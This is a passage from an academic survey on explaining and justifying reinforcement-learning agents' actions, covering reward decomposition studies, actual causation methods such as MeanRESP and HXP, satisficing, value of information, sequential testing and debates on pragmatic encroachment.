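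A minimal sufficient state must work in every situation, so it resembles a global reason more than a local one. It also doesn't identify the best action. Three clinical variables may be enough for choosing a dose, but justifying one patient's dose still requires giving that patient's values for the variables and explaining why they favour that dose over the others.

An agent can also know how good its situation is without knowing what to do. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right towards a goal. Its distance from the goal determines exactly how much reward it can still expect, but a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right are equally far away and require opposite moves. A justification that reported only the distance would therefore give the correct expected reward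 but no reason to prefer either direction.

### What people learn from reward components

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward components on 124 people with no background in AI, who watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. A second also saw bars for the predicted reward of each type, a third also saw maps of the parts of the input that affected the predictions, and a fourth saw the game with both bars and maps.

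Afterwards, the participants described how the agent made its decisions. People who had seen the bars gave better descriptions on average than people who had not, but only the group with both aids did significantly better than the group with neither. The aids didn't make people better at predicting the agent's next move as the session went on. For three of the decisions, the group with the most information made the worst predictions, and some of its members complained that there was too much to consider.

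Later studies used an easier test, asking people which of two rewards an agent valued more. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the bars helped people judge simulated drivers (127 participants) and Pac-Man players (159 participants). People still had trouble identifying an agent's priority when the two rewards were close in value. When one driver earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, even the best-informed group identified its priority only 55% of the time.

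*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added short videos that show what happened after the driver's action alongside what would have happened after its second choice. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| What people saw | Study of 115 people | Study of 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the driver's behaviour | 31% | Not tested |
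| Paired videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward components | 45% | 48% |
| Both videos and components | 64% | 63% |

The combined explanation clearly worked best, but 26 of the 49 people who tried all three explanations ranked it last, so users' stated preferences are a poor guide to which explanations inform them.

In all three papers, participants had to work out how the agent behaves or what it values. They never had to judge whether the agent's action was the right one, so the results support reward components as explanations much more than as justifications.

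### When the values are wrong

The comparison is only as reliable as the agent's value estimates. The agent in Anderson and colleagues' game predicted heavy penalties for damaging its allies, even for actions that attacked enemies. It had learned these estimates while exploring, when it sometimes attacked allies at random, and they persisted after it stopped exploring. Only eight participants noticed the error, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

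Some learning methods produce much worse errors. One called HRA learns each component as if the agent will pursue only that component from the next step on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it on a grid where the agent should step onto a treasure and end the game. Instead, the agent walked into a wall until time ran out. HRA had learned the gold component as if the agent would go for the gold next, and the treasure component as if it would go for the treasure. Any move that kept the game going therefore seemed to lead to both, and the agent repeated this calculation at every step.

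The components accurately explain why this agent hits the wall, because it acts on their sum, but they don't justify the action, because the agent never gets the predicted gold. The distinction also matters for the user studies. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA and describe the bars as reflecting the agent's true decision-making, which can be correct even if the bars poorly predict the rewards the agent will get.

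Juozapaitis and colleagues fix the problem by updating every component as if the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that the components then converge to their correct values if the agent stores a separate value for each action in each state. The proof doesn't hold for neural networks, which large problems require.

Errors matter most when the actions are close in value. In the example with advantages of 4, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 3 and 2, a₁ leads by 3. An error of slightly more than 0.6 in each of the five differences could put a₂ ahead. An auditor who knows roughly how large the errors are can at least check whether the lead exceeds their total. Components also make some errors easier to spot. The researchers noticed that HRA predicted large positive values for components that only give penalties, and traced the fault to the software that trained the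 network.

### The reward function as a premise

Even perfect values show only that an action is best for the given reward function. Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge in a later paper, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, that their method can't justify the reward function or the model of how the world responds. The students who disagreed because of their career plans were rejecting the reward function, so a proof of optimality could not have answered their objection.

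Comparing actions by each component of the reward lets people inspect this premise. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. The reward included penalties for crashing and also "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide an agent while it learns. The researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most in the agent's choices near the landing pad. Instead, the agent's actions beat the alternatives mainly because of the shaping rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad. The agent landed safely, so its actions may well have been right, but the reasons that made them best weren't the ones its designers ultimately cared about, which a single total would have hidden.

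However, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) notes that designers must build both the agent and its reward function to provide these reward components. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries to relax this requirement by learning which factors in the state account for each component, even when the components' values are unknown beforehand. Neither approach will show a factor that the reward function ignores entirely.

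Another option is to make the comparison independent of the reward. Two actions differ in how often each future state follows them, and any bounded reward function turns those differences into a ranking. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) proves that one can discard everything the actions' futures have in common and still rank the actions under any such function. An auditor who kept these differences could check whether an action remains best under another reward function. But the record covers all possible future states, so it is much larger than the one or two terms that a student could read.

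### Near ties and good-enough actions

Proofs that an action is optimal are longest when an alternative is nearly as good, which is when the choice matters least. If the best action is worth 100 and the runner-up 99.9, the proof may need every term to establish a negligible difference. If two actions are tied, no set of terms can prove that one is strictly better. Khan and colleagues state that a sufficient explanation always exists, but this is true only if the action must be at least as good as the alternatives, rather than strictly better, and their paper alternates between these two conditions. They also suggest that a long explanation is informative because it reveals a close alternative. It does, but readers could learn the same thing from one sentence stating that the alternative is close.

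The better reply is to ask for less. *Satisficing* means choosing an option that meets a set standard, whether or not it is the best. Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, give a formal version for whole policies. A policy π is good enough from state s if

V^π(s) / V*(s) ≥ ε

where V^π(s) is the policy's expected total reward, V*(s) is the highest achievable one and ε is a fraction that the user chooses. Applied to the action with terms of 90 and 10, a standard of ε = 0.9 requires a value of at least 90. The first term alone proves that the action meets it, and the alternative worth 95 no longer makes the proof any longer. The alternative also meets the standard, so an agent that chose it would be equally justified.

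Brindise and colleagues use this test to offer people several different routes. Their program marks out a corridor of states and solves a harder version of the problem. In that version, leaving the corridor ends the run with no further reward, and reaching its far end earns the best value available from there. A route's value in the harder problem can't exceed its true value, so a route that passes the test there is certainly good enough.

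The ratio has a weakness that Khan and colleagues' method avoids. Suppose two policies for a ten-step task are worth 50 and 100. Adding 90 to the reward for every step raises them to 950 and 1,000, and the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.95 although the choice is the same. The difference between the values stays at 50, so a limit on the difference would avoid this problem. A policy that succeeds once in a hundred runs can also pass any test of expected value if the reward for success is large enough, so the paper adds a lower bound on the chance of reaching the end of the corridor.

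Choosing ε requires judging what is at stake. A 10% loss may be trivial for a delivery route but unacceptable for a drug dose.

### Contrast with a named alternative plan

Other researchers show what another plan would have gained and lost, and leave the final judgement to the user. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) compares the expected outcomes of the agent's policy with those of any other policy. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan describe a planner that finds the alternatives itself, and they tested whether this helps people judge a plan.

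Their robot crosses a building using a plan that minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each of these three objectives, the planner searches for another plan that does better on that objective while worsening the others as little as possible. It considers only *Pareto-optimal* plans, those that no other plan can improve on in one respect without doing worse in another. The explanation might then be that another route would save five minutes but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4, which outweighs the time saved in the weighted sum. If no plan can do better on some objective, the robot reports that instead.

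This partly answers the objection that a proof of optimality assumes the reward is correct. Users can understand minutes and collisions without knowing the robot's scoring system, so a user who weighs them differently can reject the plan. But the user still sees only the objectives the designer included.

In the experiment, 99 people judged whether a proposed route was the best one for a set of preferences that the researchers gave them, such as a price for each second of travel. Half the routes were best for those preferences, and the planner had computed the others with different weights. Everyone saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, but only half the participants also saw the alternatives. Seeing them multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. The paper describes these people as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which confuses odds with probabilities.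 For a typical participant, its statistical model implies the following chances of a correct answer:

| | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| The route fits the preferences | 68% | 89% |
| The route doesn't fit them | 44% | 75% |

This is better evidence for justification than the studies of reward components, because the participants had to decide whether the plan was right for someone with known preferences. Even when they could see the alternatives, they missed about a quarter of the unsuitable routes. They were also about as confident judging those routes as judging the suitable ones.

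## The causes of an action and its later effects

A proof that an action is better than its alternatives doesn't show what caused the action or what effects it had. Sufficient reasons only partly explain these causes and effects, because a fact can guarantee a result without causing it.

### Two rocks and a bottle

In a standard example from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it stood. Either throw would have been enough on its own to break the bottle, so {Suzy throws} and {Billy throws} are both minimal sufficient reasons for the bottle breaking, even though only Suzy broke it.

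The simplest test for a cause is to remove the event and see whether the result changes. That test fails here because if either Suzy or Billy had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. Neither throw was necessary, so by this test neither caused the bottle to break.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause gets round this with a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with an equation for each one that fixes its value from the others:

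Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws AND NOT Suzy hits

bottle breaks = Suzy hits OR Billy hits

In the 2005 version of the definition, a fact is a cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the result both occurred.
2. One can set some of the other variables to chosen values (a *contingency*) so that changing the fact would then prevent the result.
3. With the fact restored, the result still occurs under all or any part of the contingency, even if one holds any of the remaining variables at their actual values.

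An *actual cause* is a minimal set of facts that meets these conditions. For Suzy's throw, the contingency is that Billy doesn't throw. The bottle then breaks if and only if Suzy throws, so her throw meets the conditions. For Billy's throw, the natural contingency is that Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then breaks if and only if Billy throws, but the third condition lets us hold "Billy hits" at its actual value, "no", and the bottle then survives even though he throws. No other contingency makes his throw an actual cause.

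Whether a throw counts as a cause depends on the model's intermediate variables. If the model contains only the equation "bottle breaks = Suzy throws OR Billy throws", the two throws are interchangeable and both count as causes. More generally, when yes-or-no facts determine a result directly, a single fact is a cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive explanation, because the other changes in that explanation can serve as the contingency. By the duality between the two kinds of explanation, this is equivalent to belonging to some minimal sufficient reason. All three facts in the refund rule are therefore causes.

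When either of two grounds is sufficient for a refund, only one of them may have caused it. Suppose the agent pays as soon as it either receives a manager's approval or finishes checking the records, and the approval arrives first. The approval triggered the payment, although finishing the check would also have been enough. An auditor needs a model that includes the order of events to identify which ground was the cause.

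### Turning a policy's calculation into a causal model

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, apply these ideas to agents that plan with a Markov decision process. Such an agent works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

This calculation is itself a causal model, in which the probabilities and rewards determine the values, and the values determine the action. Causes in this model run backwards in time, because the value of a later state helps determine the value of an earlier one.

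The method can therefore test four kinds of cause. The examples in the table come from the refund agent that looks up a charge before paying.

| Possible cause | Example of an explanation |
|---|---|
| State factors | The customer has reported a duplicate charge |
| Rewards | A mistaken refund costs 50 |
| Transition probabilities | One in ten such reports is wrong |
| Future states and their values | The search may lead to a correct refund |

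The cost of 50 for a mistaken refund is a cause of the agent's looking up the charge first, because without that cost, refunding immediately would be worth 9 and looking up the charge first only 8. To find which state factors are causes, Nashed and colleagues hold the policy fixed and ask what it would do in another state, while for rewards and probabilities they hold the state fixed and let the policy change. Most earlier methods handled only one kind of cause, such as rewards in Khan and colleagues' method.

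One test case is a robot at a junction. Going left leads to goal 1 (worth 80) with probability 0.4 and goal 2 (worth −50) with probability 0.6. Going right leads to goal 3 (worth −40) with probability 0.99 and goal 4 (worth 100) with probability 0.01. If we ignore the smaller deductions for travel and repairs, the expected value of going left is 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 2 and that of going right is −0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 100 = −38.6, so the robot goes left.

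Each reward can range from −100 to 100. Lowering the reward for goal 1 to −100 would make going left worth −70, and raising the reward for goal 3 to 100 would make going right worth 100. Either change would make the robot go right. If the reward for goal 2 were lowered to −100, going left would be worth −28, which is still more than going right. The reward for goal 4 is already at its maximum. Nashed and colleagues therefore report the rewards for goals 1 and 3 as the causes.

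That list seems to include only rewards that matter when changed one at a time, which is the removal test again. If contingencies are allowed, goal 2 should count too. If goal 1 were worth 0, the robot would still go left, but also lowering goal 2 to −100 would make it go right.

Another version of the case shows how a correct causal explanation can reveal a bad objective. When the designers gave the robot 2 points for each repair instead of deducting 1, the reward for goal 1 stopped being a cause of its action. The robot planned to visit the service point and repair itself over and over, which was optimal for those rewards but meant it would never reach goal 1.

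### Scores and approximations

A fact's *responsibility* is 1 / (1 + the number of variables in the contingency). Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2 because one other variable has to change before her throw makes a difference. If she had thrown alone, its responsibility would have been 1.

Nashed and colleagues' algorithm, MeanRESP, averages this over many contingencies. For each candidate set of facts, it tries contingencies that don't change the action by themselves, then alters the candidate and counts how often the action changes. Larger contingencies add less to the score. The exact version has to go through every combination, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The paper offers several ways to cut it down:

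- Cap the size of the contingencies, or test only a random sample of them.
- Treat numbers that follow one rule as a single variable. For example, one chance of slipping may apply everywhere on a grid.
- Look only a fixed number of steps ahead.
- At each step ahead, keep only the few future states that contribute most to the present value.

Random sampling never reports a false cause, because MeanRESP gives a fact a positive score only after finding a contingency that shows its influence. It can miss true causes, but the chance of missing one with responsibility ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for ρ = 0.1 and n = 50. The guarantee against false causes applies only within the model, so if the model is wrong, a reported cause may not be a cause in the world.

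The choice of definition also affects which facts rank highest. Nashed and colleagues compared Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 definitions, along with Shapley values, in four simulated environments. The two causal definitions sometimes agreed less with each other than with Shapley values, and the top-ranked facts differed by roughly 10–20% on average. The researchers see no reason from first principles to prefer one variant of their scoring to another, so an auditor should know which one produced the list.

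When MeanRESP tests state factors, it goes directly from the present facts to the action, so it can't identify which of two sufficient grounds the agent acted on first. The short version of the bottle model has the same limitation. MeanRESP can explain why the agent chose an action, but not why a chance event that resulted from it turned out as it did. If the policy is a neural network, only the state factors can be tested meaningfully, because the network doesn't expose its rewards and probabilities in a readable form.

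### Which causes people prefer

The researchers ran two studies with about 200 people each, using clips of a simulated car on a motorway. In the first, people watched three clips and ranked seven explanations of each by how well they would help someone understand the car. MeanRESP produced four of the explanations, one for each kind of cause, and three older methods that don't analyse causes produced the rest.

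Within each kind of information, people preferred the causal explanation. The kind of information also mattered, since an older method that names facts about the present state ranked above MeanRESP's explanations from rewards and probabilities. People liked MeanRESP's explanations from present states and from future states best, with no significant difference between the two.

The longer explanations may have had an advantage. One older method's explanation of a lane change included only the fact that the car was in the left lane, while MeanRESP's also included the facts that a collision was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. MeanRESP's explanation is plainly better, but a longer list of relevant-looking facts might also have beaten the older method's, even if none of them caused the lane change.

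In the second study, half the participants imagined being a passenger and half imagined being a driver who could take over. Everyone rated single explanations for trust, understanding and whether an explanation was needed. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations based on future states. Across all the explanations, the three ratings correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.69. No participant in either study had to work out what the car would do or identify a wrong explanation, so the results measure how appealing the explanations were.

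### The chain from an action to its reward

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, look at what an action leads to. Their *action influence model* is a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action. In a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train marines or attack. When the agent trains marines, its depots and barracks affect how many units it has, and when it attacks, its units affect how much of the enemy it destroys.

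People draw the arrows between variables by hand. The program then fits the equations to records from the agent's training, so it can estimate how much each variable would change. To explain an action, it follows the arrows from the first variable the action affects to the rewards at the end.

A full chain can be long, so the researchers define a *minimally complete* explanation that keeps only the first link, which gives the action's immediate purpose, and the last, which gives the goal. For a "why not" question, the program also builds a chain for the other action and reports where the two chains differ.

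The method drops the middle links because of their position and doesn't test whether the explanation still works without them, so "minimally complete" has little to do with a minimal sufficient reason. Suppose the refund agent looks up the charge, sees that it is a duplicate, confirms that it is eligible, issues the refund, and returns the money. The first and last links leave out eligibility, one of the two facts that make the refund permissible.

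Madumal and colleagues' main example leaves out a causal link that the definition would include. The agent builds supply depots, which let it have more units, and those units destroy the enemy. The printed explanation includes the depots and the destruction but not the units, so a newcomer to the game can't see how a depot helps.

They tested the explanations on 120 people in four groups of 30. Each person watched five clips of the game and could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. Participants then predicted the agent's next move in eight new clips, scoring 2 for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

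| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables, using one of Khan and colleagues' templates | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The plain causal chain did significantly better than the relevant variables (p = 0.034) and no explanation (p = 0.006), but the detailed version did not. The scale slightly inflates everyone's score, since a person who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8. The researchers repeated the analysis with no points for that answer, and the plain chain still did better.

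The people who saw causal chains predicted better than those who saw relevant variables or nothing, but they didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher than either group did. The explanations didn't significantly increase trust either. If people can understand better without noticing, their ratings are a weak guide to whether an explanation taught them anything.

### What an action makes possible

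Some actions matter mainly because they allow a later one. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on the action influence model and analyzes 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about agents in StarCraft II. People often explained an action by a later one that depended on it, such as building barracks to train soldiers. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm allows ice to form, and the ice causes an accident the next day.

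The paper also points out a flaw in the earlier method. Its equations describe how the environment responds, so they show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. The new method has three parts:

1. A small decision tree learns to imitate the agent's policy, and the tests on the way to an action serve as the reasons for it.
2. The hand-drawn causal graph removes any reasons that don't lie on the action's causal chain.
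3. A neural network trained on sequences of past actions predicts the later action that the present one enables.

A *distal explanation* might be that the agent trains marines because it has fewer units than it needs, and that training them will enable it to attack and destroy the enemy. This kind of explanation includes the middle link again, at least when that link is an action.

The tree correctly predicted 97% of the StarCraft agent's actions, but only 68% of a simulated two-legged walker's. When the prediction is wrong, an explanation based on the tree gives reasons for an action the agent didn't take. Even when the prediction is right, the agent may have chosen the action for different reasons.

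Ninety people then tried the explanations in three scenarios built with StarCraft's graphics. Each person saw a different type of explanation in each scenario and answered four prediction questions afterwards.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

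The figures are shares of correct answers, and the paper gives two different figures for causal chains in the first scenario. Distal explanations beat no explanation in every task, but they beat causal chains significantly only in the collaborative one. In that task, people chose their own next action to support the agent's, whereas in the others they predicted the agent's next action. An explanation that names the next step of the plan is especially useful for choosing a supporting action, so the large gain may reflect better coordination more than better understanding of why the agent acted.

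### Scoring past actions by a later condition

Someone who already has the record of a run may want to know which of its actions mattered for how it ended. *History explanation based on predicates* (HXP) gives each past action a score for this. A *predicate* is a condition on the state, such as "the customer has the money". For a condition d and a horizon of k steps,

importance(s, a) = P(d after k steps, starting with a) − average over the other actions a′ of P(d after k steps, starting with a′)

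In every case, the agent follows its usual policy after the first action. Scores range from −1 to 1, and the program shows the user the highest-scoring actions.

Comparing an action with the average alternative can be misleading. If the chosen action gives a 60% chance of success and the others give 90% and 10%, the alternatives average 50% and the action scores +0.1, even though one alternative was much better. A positive score therefore doesn't justify the action.

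HXP also has the weakness of the removal test. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer at step 5, but would have paid at step 6 if it had done anything else at step 5. The customer gets the money either way, so the payment at step 5 scores 0, even though it caused the outcome, as Suzy's throw did.

The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps considered. In Frozen Lake, a game in which a character crosses slippery ice, each move has up to three outcomes, so a 12-step run has up to 3¹² = 531,441 possible paths. The backward version by Saulières and colleagues, which explained why Bob wasn't hungry by way of his shopping, avoids this by working back from the end in short stretches, with a new condition for each. A four-step stretch has at most 81 paths.

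They tried this on Frozen Lake, Connect 4 and a task in which four drones spread out to observe an area. The table lists the highest score in each stretch of one run, starting with the last.

| Task | Last stretch | Second to last | Third to last | Fourth to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: reach the goal | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0 | – |
| Connect 4: win | 0.726 | 0.113 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Drones: cover an area with no trees or overlap | 0.114 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

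Each explanation took between 2 and 13 seconds. In Connect 4, three of the four selected moves helped build the winning diagonal, which makes sense. But two of them had scores of only 0.003, because the intermediate conditions had become so specific (one described the entire board) that hardly any action affected the chance of meeting them.

To save time, the program also used only ten sampled states to estimate whether a set of facts was sufficient. If the true share of suitable states is 70%, an estimate from ten samples will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. Another run could therefore easily select different facts and then different actions.

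The researchers chose these worked examples, and they had no user study or independent record of which actions mattered. Saulières and colleagues warn that causation becomes diluted as the program moves back, since each step finds only a possible cause of the previous possible cause. The actions near the end of a run therefore have the firmest support.

### Where the causal model comes from

All these methods require a model of how one thing affects another. Nashed and colleagues take the agent's planning model as given, and HXP needs the exact or approximate probability of every transition. The action influence and distal methods learn numerical relationships from data but rely on people to draw the causal graph. This may be infeasible in larger domains, according to the distal paper, which proposes learning the graph while the agent trains.

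In the bottle example, two models can predict the same result for every combination of throws and still differ on whether Billy's throw was a cause. Testing those predictions won't show which model is right. An auditor needs evidence about the steps between the throws and the result, such as a record of when each rock arrived.

Designers also decide which variables may count as causes. Nashed and colleagues give the example of a house fire, which needs oxygen, though investigators normally treat oxygen as background. The same choice can hide a fault. If the designers of the refund agent treat its reward function as background, the function will never appear as a cause in any explanation, however badly they wrote it.

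A simulator can replace a hand-drawn graph. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) have a language model investigate driving decisions by querying a simulator. Queries can remove a vehicle, add one, or change how one behaves from a chosen moment. In their example, a car changed lanes after another car moved in front of it. Without the other car in the simulation, the first car stayed in its lane, so the explanation gives the other car's move as the cause.

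Across ten scenarios and five language models, this raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% over the baselines. For four of the models, it also made the explanations 23% better for predicting where a car was heading. Another language model did the judging, so the first result shows that the explanations convinced a model. The predictions behind the second result can at least be scored as right or wrong.

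The simulator has to predict the other drivers' reactions correctly, and it still has the problem of the two rocks. If two cars had each blocked the lane, the lane change would still have happened with either one removed, so removing one car at a time would have wrongly suggested that neither was a cause.

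## When to stop gathering evidence and act

An auditor can trace an action's causes and effects afterwards, but the agent has to choose beforehand, usually with evidence that makes success likely but not certain. Unlike logical sufficiency, which is all or nothing, the strength of evidence comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose an action gains G if the agent is right about some fact and loses L if it is wrong, while not acting gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of being right, the action's expected value is pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when

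p > L / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 90, the agent should act only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Passing this threshold isn't enough if the agent can still investigate. Suppose p = 0.92 and a perfect check costs 1.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | | 0 |
| Act now | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 | 2.0 |
| Check, then act only if the check confirms | 0.92 × 10 − 1 | 8.2 |

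The threshold compares acting with doing nothing and leaves out the option of checking first. Above the threshold, a perfect check saves the agent from a possible loss, which is worth (1 − p)L on average. Below it, the check lets the agent make a gain it would have missed, which is worth pG on average. If the check costs 1, it is the best option whenever p is between 0.1 and about 0.989. The agent should do nothing if p is below that range and act without checking if p is above it. The check is worth most when p is 0.9, where acting and doing nothing are equally good.

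### The value of information

Real checks make mistakes, so one needs a more general way to value them. Dong, Hu and colleagues apply the standard one, which they credit to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), to agents that can question their users in *Value of Information* (2026). Let b be the agent's present beliefs, V(b) the expected value of the best action given those beliefs, and b_y its beliefs after getting the answer y. The value of asking a question is

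VoI = (sum over answers y of P(y) × V(b_y)) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the time and resources it takes to answer, and acts once no question is worth asking. On this account, evidence is sufficient when further investigation isn't worthwhile, however probable or improbable the agent's conclusion is.

Information has value only if it could change the decision. At p = 0.92, a check that is right 95% of the time is worth 6.38 before subtracting its cost. One that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, even if it is free, because a negative result would lower the probability only to 0.904 and the agent would act either way.

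An agent that values questions one at a time can also stop too early. Suppose no manager has approved the refund, and the charge has independent 50% chances of being a duplicate and of being eligible. If the agent learns only that the charge is a duplicate, or only that it is eligible, the refund is still 50% likely to be correct, so the agent won't pay. Each question alone therefore has a value of zero, but together they are worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, so it would ask neither.

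### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop collecting observations, originally for quality control in factories. His test compares two hypotheses, such as "the charge is a duplicate" and "it is not". After each observation, one calculates the likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of all the observations so far under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. The test accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio reaches an upper boundary A, accepts the second if it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise calls for another observation. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting the first hypothesis near α, and of wrongly rejecting it near β, one sets

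A ≈ (1 − β) / α and B ≈ β / (1 − α)

Suppose the refund agent can run independent checks that are each right 80% of the time. A check that confirms the duplicate multiplies the ratio by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and one that contradicts it divides the ratio by 4. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the boundaries are 90 and about 0.1. The agent pays once confirmations outnumber contradictions by four, and refuses once contradictions outnumber confirmations by two. It needs more evidence to pay because the designer tolerates fewer wrong payments than wrong refusals. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

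*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, describes setting the boundaries on the probability itself instead. That probability depends only on the starting beliefs and the evidence, so it remains valid whatever stopping rule the agent used.

Wald's arithmetic depends on the checks making independent errors, so an agent that searches the same faulty database four times has only one piece of evidence.

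### Irreversible actions and delay

Irreversibility matters mostly because it raises L, the loss from a mistake. If the company can recover a mistaken refund, so that L is 10 instead of 90, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.5. At p = 0.92, acting now is then worth 9.2 − 0.8 = 8.4, which beats the 8.2 from checking first. Evidence that justifies a reversible action may therefore not justify an irreversible one.

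Doing nothing can also be irreversible, for example if the customer leaves. If not acting loses 5, the original threshold for acting falls from 0.9 to 0.85. Delay can also shrink the gain, but in the original example it would have to destroy about two thirds of the gain for acting now to be as good as checking.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), Ding, Tomlin and Durrett study delay with a puzzle in which one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can pick a box immediately or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the final reward by γ. They say the optimal rule is to pick a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the likeliest box. This is correct for two boxes, where one check reveals where the prize is, but with three boxes it can lead to too much checking. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ is 0.6, the agent should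 check first under this rule, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.48, while picking at once is worth 0.5.

Qwen3-8B, a small language model, matched the reference policy in 23% of 100 three-box puzzles when it didn't know the probabilities, and in 94% when it did. This improvement is unsurprising, because nobody can follow the policy without the probabilities. A more informative result is the model's 20% match rate when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason step by step before acting.

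### Whether the stakes affect what one knows

These calculations use the evidence to set the probability and the stakes to set how high it must be before one acts. Some philosophers doubt that evidence and stakes have such separate roles. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, object that standard theories of rational action give knowledge no role, although people constantly appeal to it when they judge each other's actions. Under their proposed knowledge norm of action, when a choice depends on whether something is true, one may treat it as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it.

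The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that people often act rationally without knowing which option is best. They choose one with a good chance of success and few drawbacks, and don't deserve blame if it fails. Hawthorne and Stanley can say that these people act on a probability that they do know. This preserves the principle, but people and software agents usually don't know such probabilities with any precision.

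The argument about stakes starts from three plausible claims that conflict:

- One can know something despite a small chance of being wrong.
- If one knows something, it is well enough supported to act on.
- Whether one knows something doesn't depend on what is at stake.

Suppose the evidence makes it 95% likely that a charge is a duplicate, and that this is enough for the agent to know it's a duplicate when a mistaken refund would lose 10. The threshold is 50%, so the agent may issue the refund. If a mistake would lose 990, the threshold rises to 99% and the agent shouldn't issue it. By the second claim, the agent then doesn't know that the charge is a duplicate, although its evidence is the same.

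Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath give up the third claim. They call the effect of practical circumstances on what someone knows *pragmatic encroachment*. In *Pragmatic encroachment*, they argue that these circumstances also affect whether a proposition is well enough supported to be a reason for believing other things. A critic can accept the link between knowledge and reasons but deny that the stakes affect knowledge. In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, McGrath examines one such reply, which holds that something can defeat a reason that knowledge provides. The agent could then know that the charge is a duplicate, and so have a reason to pay, but the risk of losing 990 would defeat that reason. The disputants may also mean different things by "stakes". In *What's A(t) Stake?*, Baumann (2024) distinguishes the stakes attached to events, to knowledge and to actions.

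Judging an agent is clearer when justified belief is kept separate from justified action. An agent that puts the chance that a charge is a duplicate at 95% may be justified in believing that it is, but not in making an irreversible payment. An agent can also be justified in acting on a possibility it isn't justified in believing. If freezing a stolen card gains 90 and freezing a safe one loses 10, the threshold for freezing a card is a 10% chance of theft. A bank's agent that puts the chance at 20% is justified in freezing the card, but not in believing that someone stole it. An auditor can record the strength of the evidence and the threshold separately without settling what counts as knowledge.

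### Do models respond to the stakes?

Abstaining from a question is the simplest case of not acting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, that a correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model should then answer only if its confidence is above λ / (1 + λ), which is L / (G + L) with G = 1. At the largest penalty, 100, that is about 99%. But the models answered nearly every question at every penalty, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

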